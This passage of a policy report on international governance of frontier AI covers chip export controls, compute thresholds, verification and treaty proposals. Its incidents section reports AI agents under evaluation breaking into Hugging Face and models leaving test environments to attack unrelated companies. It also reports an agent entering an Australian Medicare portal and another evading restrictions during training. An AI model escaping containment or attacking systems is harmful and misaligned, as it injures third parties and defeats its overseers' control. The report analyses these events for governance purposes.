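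The division of tasks is better developed. The institutes test models, the scientific panels summarise evidence, the EU and the states make binding rules, and the US-China dialogue is meant to handle crises between rivals. This resembles the differentiation that Henning and Pratt describe, but several bodies still do the same job, and nobody has arranged for one evaluator to rely on another's results. European law requires outside evaluation, the Accord requires outside audits, and Trump's June order provides for government review before release.

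The voluntary measures also tend to cover the same companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the White House Accord. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Accord. A fourth commitment from Anthropic would do little about risks from DeepSeek or from a small company that has made no commitments. Military AI is another gap, because the EU's Act, the Council of Europe convention and the UN panel all exclude it. The Shenzhen understanding covers military AI, but it is unwritten and depends on two leaders remembering and respecting it.

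The United States, China and the EU share few binding AI rules, so governments feel little of the pressure Gehring and Faude describe to reconcile rules. Companies feel more of it, because a developer that must send different reports to the EU, California and soon New York would save money if all three accepted the same form. It also has the lawyers and lobbyists to ask for one. Companies would have less reason to ask that the form cover more incidents.

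## Computer chips as a point of control

Most measures on frontier AI concern what a company does with its models. Chip controls apply earlier, by limiting who can get the hardware to train a model. They resemble the trigger lists of the nuclear supplier clubs, except that one government, the United States, writes most of the rules and has changed them nearly every year since 2022.

### Why chips

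Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms and computing power. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* explained in 2023 that governments have little hope of controlling data and algorithms, which people can copy and share, but that only a few companies supply the chips that provide computing power. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only producer of the machines that print the finest circuits.

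Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. To carry out 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and in practice manage about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, they would draw about 40 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a building that holds this many chips, and the power company would know about it.

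Uranium is easier to control than a trained AI model in one respect, because it cannot be copied. A model is a file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so a country that loses access to new chips cannot rely on its old ones for long.

### From a chip's design to a training run

A Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model could design its own chip and order it from TSMC. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Manufacturers must now presume that an advanced chip is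 for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts its designer. A rule of November 2026 tightened this requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), some designers in friendly countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption.

The company could instead use a Chinese factory, but the factory needs foreign equipment. The United States has restricted sales of this equipment since 2022. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more machines and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made products because their makers use American software or tools.

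Buying Nvidia's chips directly requires an American export licence. Renting them in a third country was easier until November 2026, when the United States began to restrict rentals too.

The last point of control would be a duty to declare the training run. Developers must notify the EU's AI Office of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made American developers report runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. No government has to tell other governments about a run on its own territory.

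### How the controls became national

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including computers and chip-making tools, and apply them through national law. They can change the lists only by consensus, so adding new chip controls would require the agreement of Russia, which is a member. Other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

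Besides the difficulty with Russia, the Arrangement does not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. Its founding document also says that the Arrangement is not directed against any state, whereas American chip controls are aimed mainly at China.

The United States therefore imposed export controls alone in October 2022, then pressed the other countries that make chip-making equipment to follow. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of this equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, extended its controls to some of the next most advanced that September. In 2024 the United States waived some licence requirements for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on quantum and chip technology. This produced something close to an updated Wassenaar list without Russia's consent.

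Three governments could control chipmaking equipment because so few companies make it. But it took them almost a year, and Chinese buyers used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, though ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders.

### American rules since 2022

The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, for example, has a TPP of nearly 16,000.

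In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026.

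American policy on chip sales to China has both tightened and loosened. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the related H100 but two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to prevent unauthorised customers from using it remotely. The American government also takes 25% of the revenue. A supplier club could not easily charge such a fee, because paying one member would make the others doubt that the controls were about security.

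The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented chips. BIS had earlier advised that export rules do not apply to renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. This limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would need just over a year to carry out 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26, so the limit is strict by the standards of frontier training.

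The rule applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. It seems to let a Chinese company rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for a large training run but adequate for many experiments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre doesn't provide this information, they must resolve that red flag before shipping. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

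The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres in his country will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The legal basis for the remote access rule is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the text was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules, and officials who did not want this one may be slow to enforce it.

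### What reached China

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for H200s and a comparable chip from AMD, another American designer. BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that the two companies asked to sell to Chinese-linked buyers, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba sought and all 150,000 that Tencent sought.

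Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the 879,000 the US approved. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official described shipments as very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping without saying why (Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. China caused some of the delay, because it did not allow purchases until the quarter before those sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

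More than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Critics called this a failure of review. Business Today reports that Tencent was the only one of the four companies on the Pentagon's list when officials approved their licences.

Smuggled chips do not appear in these records. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The United States is also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted chips to China, but has not established that it did. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several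 hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to support any precise claim about how well the controls work.

The performance of Chinese models is an indirect measure. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by an average of about three months. The two estimates use different comparisons, and both predate the strongest models of 2026.

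If the controls worked only partly, one would expect a lag of several months, but the same lag might have appeared without them, since American companies started ahead and had more money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His statement carries some weight because he was trying to build a frontier model, though a founder also has reason to blame a foreign government. The controls seem to have gained the United States some months at most, and an open-weight release can quickly give away much of that advantage.

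### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

DeepSeek also shows why it is hard to base rules on a number of operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters that a model uses for each piece of text, times the number of pieces. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on H800s, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

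DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and scored lower on most of the same tests. On that estimate, DeepSeek got a better result with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that efficiency improved nearly threefold a year or more. The comparison is rough because V3 may have learned partly from text that other companies' models had written.

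*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives a broader but similar estimate. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, used a wider set of tests and found higher figures, so a rate of six times a year is high but not absurd.

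If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a result that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. The table starts from 10^26 operations and shows how many would be needed two years later. The last column gives the number of H100s that could do the work in 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
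| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 8,900 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |

If the computing needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, a model equal to one at California's threshold would only just reach the EU's threshold two years later. If it fell sixfold each year, the model would be well below both thresholds. The 800 chips would draw little more than a megawatt, which is ordinary for a data centre, and the new American limit on rented computing, about 750 chips, would barely stop it.

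These rates may not hold for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. If so, small groups would catch up later than the table suggests.

Frontier developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer remarkable. It also misses efficient models that match last year's leaders. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a pause in frontier development, so they have a reason to prefer low limits, but the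 method would also suit a milder rule. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law. An international agreement that needed every party's consent would be harder to update, as the Wassenaar Arrangement has shown.

Revising the number would not account for models that become more capable when their developers spend more compute on using them, for instance by letting them reason for longer or try a problem many times. Daley points out that such methods can add new abilities without a new training run. He still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run leaves evidence before the model exists, but he regards it as a temporary indicator. Limits on chips have an advantage here because they can cover both training and use. The American rule on rented computing, for example, counts capacity whether a customer trains a model with it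 or runs one, with an exception for systems that recommend products or posts.

### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Export controls restrict a rival without its cooperation, but a limit on training runs would require it. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any run above a set size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that would reveal any tampering. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. Both countries could continue developing AI without surprising each other.

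As an invented example, suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and declares that it used 16,000 of them for 90 days to train a model. That accounts for about 35 million of the 108 million chip-hours available. The company says it spent the other 73 million serving customers. If this were false, those hours would be enough for a secret run of just over 10^26 operations, twice the size of the declared one. The body's inspectors would therefore have to check both the declared run and what the company did with the rest of its chips, which may include commercial secrets or work for the military.

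Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security, and Daley argues that it can reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage.

Better technology may not break this loop, because software that searches the records for a hidden run may also reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data in ten years, with better tools. Improved analysis therefore makes agreement easier only if it reduces the access inspectors need by more than it reduces the access governments will grant.

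Daley takes the political part of his argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In the dispute over muffled nuclear tests, opponents of a ban chose the technical assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be. Daley expects a similar dispute over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to catch.

He does not show that the loop is strong enough to prevent an agreement. New START inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design, and the inspections did not end because of espionage. But a covered warhead can still be counted as a single object, and no one has yet found an equally simple way to inspect a data centre without revealing sensitive information.

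The two governments may also not want an agreement. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace. If that holds for AI, no method of inspection will help bring about an agreement.

### What verification research has shown

Daley's main requirement is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to learn the one fact they need, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, without receiving the surrounding information. The inspected country should also be able to confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley does not think it is enough for inspectors to promise to ignore whatever else they see.

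Cryptography could help inspectors verify how chips are used. Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed statement of which built-in software it is running. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and they would repeat small parts of the run to check whether the results matched the snapshots. Related methods could in principle prove that a run obeyed a rule while revealing almost nothing else about it.

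Researchers have tested such ideas only on a small scale. Daley cites work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks. The work gives engineers a way to measure the risk of espionage, but it does not show that the methods would withstand a state that controls the building and has years to attack the equipment. The methods also cannot stop a rival's intelligence services from combining the results with satellite images or stolen files.

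Mauricio Baker and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But they acknowledged that nobody had yet built or seriously tested some of the technology.

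The methods also depend on knowing where the chips are. A signed record from 50,000 chips gives inspectors no information about another 20,000 that they don't know exist. The United States, which licenses exports and investigates smugglers, could not estimate to within a factor of ten how many chips reached China illegally in 2024. China would have even less reason to trust an inventory based on American records, and might not want to reveal how many chips it makes.

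To catch a secret training run before anyone can copy the finished model, Daley wants monitoring during the run, quick procedures for challenging a suspicious result, and penalties that increase in steps. He also suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start testing candidate monitoring systems together before diplomats negotiate. The scientists who developed the monitoring for the nuclear test ban worked this way and took two decades.

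## Whether a regime complex could govern frontier AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, for the most powerful AI systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Within a year many specialists had given up on a single institution and expected several overlapping ones. They still disagree about whether such an arrangement could restrain the leading companies and countries, or whether only a binding treaty could.

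### The case for several institutions

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, argues that governments have to understand AI better, widen access to it and regulate its military uses at once, so different institutions should take on different jobs. These institutions can have different members, so every country can join a scientific body while a few with similar aims move faster on a subject the rest are not ready for. Governments can also start with voluntary agreements and revise them as the technology changes, whereas a treaty would take years.

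The Carnegie Endowment paper cautions that without a leading institution, the parts of a regime complex may leave gaps or duplicate one another, and a government that dislikes one forum can build another. The paper recommends shared principles and wide participation as remedies, and cites cyberspace as a warning of what happens when major powers disagree.

The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that history, which is less bleak than the warning suggests. A UN group of experts on cyberspace first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not attack critical infrastructure. After the talks deadlocked, the General Assembly set up two competing forums in 2018, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. The split did not produce contradictory rules,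 but the rules remain voluntary, and Western governments blamed Russia for disabling a satellite network as it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) call existing AI governance a weak regime complex because its institutions mostly work alone. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter then worked with the agency to apply it. The G20 countries all endorsed fairness in AI. For the EU this meant banning some facial recognition, while China allowed software that identifies people's ethnicity.

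Roberts and colleagues would still rather strengthen these institutions than create a new one, which would face the same rivalries. But the nuclear and biological complexes developed around binding treaties, and better coordination among voluntary AI bodies would not produce one. Their partial answer is that so few governments can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. However, they found little consensus among the three in 2024, and the United States has since moved further from the EU.

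### The case for a central institution

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared AI governance with older international regimes. They thought a central body would carry more political weight and spare governments the cost of attending many separate forums. It might also be slow and hard to change, and it would have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many do. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. The NPT's rigidity illustrates the risk of lock-in.

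They also advised watching whether the separate institutions were organising themselves. The signs since then are mixed. California will accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, regards as a rival to the British and American testing institutes. China might reply that it had reason to start another organisation because it is not in the international network of such institutes.

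In 1946, governments considered a much stronger form of centralisation, the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run every dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A central AI agency would meet the same suspicion if its rules kept today's leading companies and countries ahead.

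### Proposals for a treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Auditors would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, along with its developer's security and management. A network of national safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable, though the British and American institutes currently have no power to do so. A government that doubts the danger might accept such a treaty more readily than a ban, since it would lose little unless the auditors found a problem. But it would have to let the network stop its own leading companies on evidence that experts might dispute.

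The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, published a stricter draft in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent to keep them in a monitored facility. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024.

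Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for a ban on AI vastly more capable than humans, on the grounds that nobody knows how to control it. As under the BWC, violations would be hard to prove. A developer might not know until after training whether its model was covered by the ban. A compute limit would avoid that problem but would become outdated.

The main political obstacle to any of these treaties is that the United States and China have not asked for one. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. According to The Indian Express, 20 countries and the EU signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not.

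Supporters of a treaty answer that these positions could change. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and audit limits on development. Political opinion can also move quickly after a shock. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that the atomic bomb so alarmed governments that between 1944 and 1951 they seriously discussed proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. However, none of those proposals succeeded.

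### How many developers have to take part

A treaty that only some developers obeyed might achieve little. Suppose five companies lead the field. Each has a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster if it develops AI without limits, and a 2% chance if it accepts them. If the risks are independent and n companies accept limits, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.98^n × 0.90^(5 − n)

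The yearly risk from each remaining company could rise, for example because the company saw a chance to overtake the others. The last column of the table shows how high that risk would have to be to cancel the benefit.

| Companies that accept limits | Chance of a disaster, if the others do not change | Risk per remaining company that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | – |
| 2 | 30% | 15% |
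| 3 | 24% | 21% |
| 4 | 17% | 36% |
| 5 | 10% | – |

If the agreement covers two of the five companies, the other three need to become only 1.5 times as dangerous to cancel out its benefit. If it covers four, the remaining company would have to become more than three times as dangerous. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an agreement to restrain the leading companies should take effect only once it covers most of them.

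The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked this way. It could enter into force only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It bound private chemical companies through national law. Two-thirds of the parties could also tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits applied to every party without a new ratification. The protocol's success is encouraging for a treaty on a commercial technology, but no government thought its security depended on these chemicals, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for them.

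### The arms control conditions applied to AI

AI scores unevenly on the six conditions that seemed to matter in the nuclear, biological and DNA cases. As before, each score is a judgement.

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Focal institution | Low: the EU has the strongest law, but neither the United States nor China accepts its authority |
| Aligned interests | Low: governments share a fear of criminals and accidents, but the United States and China each want the lead |
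| Few suppliers | High for the newest chips and models, low for older models that anyone can download |
| Detectability | Medium: large data centres are visible, but what the chips inside are doing is not |
| Money and staff | Medium: Britain and the United States have expert institutes, but these rely on companies for access |
| Consequences for breach | Low: the EU can impose large fines but has so far sent only questions, and no agreement penalises governments |

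AI scores badly mostly on political conditions, whereas the BWC's worst problem is technical. AI's low scores could therefore improve more easily, since two governments can decide to cooperate faster than anyone can find a way to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. But AI's high score for having few suppliers may not last, because China is trying to make its own chips and every downloadable model released is one more that no supplier controls.

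A single score also obscures differences among the tasks involved in governing AI. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, distinguished in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) between problems that one country can solve for everyone, problems where the least careful country determines the result, and problems that require mutual restraint. Issuing warnings is the first kind of problem, since an accurate warning from one government can help all the others. Export controls are the second kind, because a single careless supplier can defeat them.

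### Which tasks have a precedent

Sharing information has the best precedents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others whenever an accident may spread radiation to their territory, and it took effect that October. They could move so fast because the convention did not limit anyone's reactors. A similar duty for AI would require a government to warn others when an AI agent or a stolen model might harm systems abroad. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as an incident, which the United States and China have yet to do.

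Safety methods are harder to share than warnings. Hatz describes Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive details. Methods for securing a frontier model would probably be hard to share for the same reason.

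The DNA industry is a closer precedent for AI safety standards than nuclear weapons are. Companies wrote the first screening standard, some customers demanded it, and governments later made it a condition of funding. Roberts and colleagues point out that industry bodies have little commercial reason to write strict standards for themselves, so buyers or governments have to press for them.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to use market access to regulate AI companies. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, would admit only AI companies that accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. This would be like raising the share of sales that depends on compliance in the DNA example. The plan would not need American or Chinese consent, but it would not cover models that a company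 used only internally, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs.

Denying AI to people who would misuse it also has many precedents, including nuclear suppliers' lists, registration of dangerous pathogens and screening of customers who order DNA. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion. A company can check customers and cut them off while the model stays on its own servers, but it cannot take back the weights after publishing them. An agreement on misuse would therefore have to cover decisions to publish weights, and Chinese developers, who release many of the strongest downloadable models, would have to take part.

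Restraining the leading developers is the hardest of these tasks. The precedents, such as New START and the testing moratoria, come from governments that controlled the weapons themselves and already had enough to destroy each other. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI without first sharing some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

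### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the existing layers. In an attack from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

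OpenAI published that report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, published their own findings the same day. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Neither group has a legal right to inspect a company's records, so they could investigate only with OpenAI's cooperation. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, 16 weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

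OpenAI's announcement led to the discovery of other cases. Daalder writes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic searched its logs only after the announcement, and found that its models had left a test environment three times and attacked companies unconnected with the tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that some of this had happened as early as April.

Notice of the other incident took longer to reach the authorities. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

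A reporting deadline might not have shortened this delay, because New York's 72 hours, the EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and California's 15 days all run from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that first noticed the access on day 80 could have reported on day 84 and missed only New York's deadline, by a day. If the developer already knew in June, the delay was a failure to report. The two dates do not establish which happened, so it is unclear whether the remedy is a duty to search logs regularly or penalties for late reporting.

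Under these rules, even a prompt report would not have had to go to the Australian government. No international body is responsible for investigating such a case either. The UN Secretary-General can assemble experts after an alleged biological attack, but governments have no equivalent to call on when an AI agent crosses a border.

In both cases the layers produced some information, but slowly, and voluntary action mattered more than law. Some commentators doubt that the incidents will lead to anything stronger. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval, argues that they are too remote from most people's lives, and caused too little damage, to create lasting political pressure. The White House Accord did follow within weeks, and it deals directly with models that enter systems without permission, but it has no legal force. Governments wrote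 the binding Chernobyl convention after an accident that had spread radiation over much of Europe.

### The developers' pauses

The companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

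OpenAI went further in September, after another agent evaded its restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said that until it had better safeguards, it would pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that after internal safety tests, OpenAI had also shelved a model due for release in October.

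No authority seems to have ordered any of these pauses, though two existing rules came close to requiring them. Companies that signed the EU code promised to continue developing a model only if they judged its systemic risks acceptable, and California can fine a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Under both rules the company is the first to judge whether the danger is too great, so a less cautious company could have carried on and claimed to comply.

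The American government forced one halt that summer by another route. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government. According to Persuasion, the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, which led the company to disable both. A government can therefore stop a frontier model at home without a law written for AI. But the order restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

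These pauses are a weak precedent for restraint between rivals. Each company acted after its own incidents, and outsiders could not check whether the work had stopped. Verification may improve, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. If they keep those promises, the evaluators could confirm a future pause, but their access would still depend on the companies' permission.

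### Private companies, copied models and fast change

Critics of the nuclear analogy doubt that the history of weapons control offers many lessons for AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that the analogy exaggerates what nuclear institutions achieved. Taiwan, for example, gave up its weapons programme under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are mistaken in pointing to the IAEA as a model.

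Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many of them use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as learning which policies would fail for AI. This seems a fair reply to those who reject the analogy altogether, but it does not help anyone who wants to copy the IAEA. Each difference between the technologies still has to be examined separately.

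Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies build it. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares their chief executives to an American president who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, because a single person can decide to release a model that others then use to harm millions. Daalder objects that governments forbid companies to own nuclear weapons but leave AI almost entirely unregulated. Private ownership need not prevent control, however, since nuclear exporters are often private and their governments license each sale. In the United States, the government owned all weapons-usable material until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Companies make regulation harder mainly because they can lobby against it and can lose customers to rivals while they wait to release a model.

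Copying is a more serious difference. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian account of the essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models, whereas inspectors can track nuclear material. The DNA case offers a partial answer. Anyone can copy a virus's genetic sequence from a public database, so governments and companies check orders to have the sequence made into DNA. The equivalent for AI is to check the data centres that train models or run many copies of them. Such checks would not stop a criminal who needed only one copy on a few chips.

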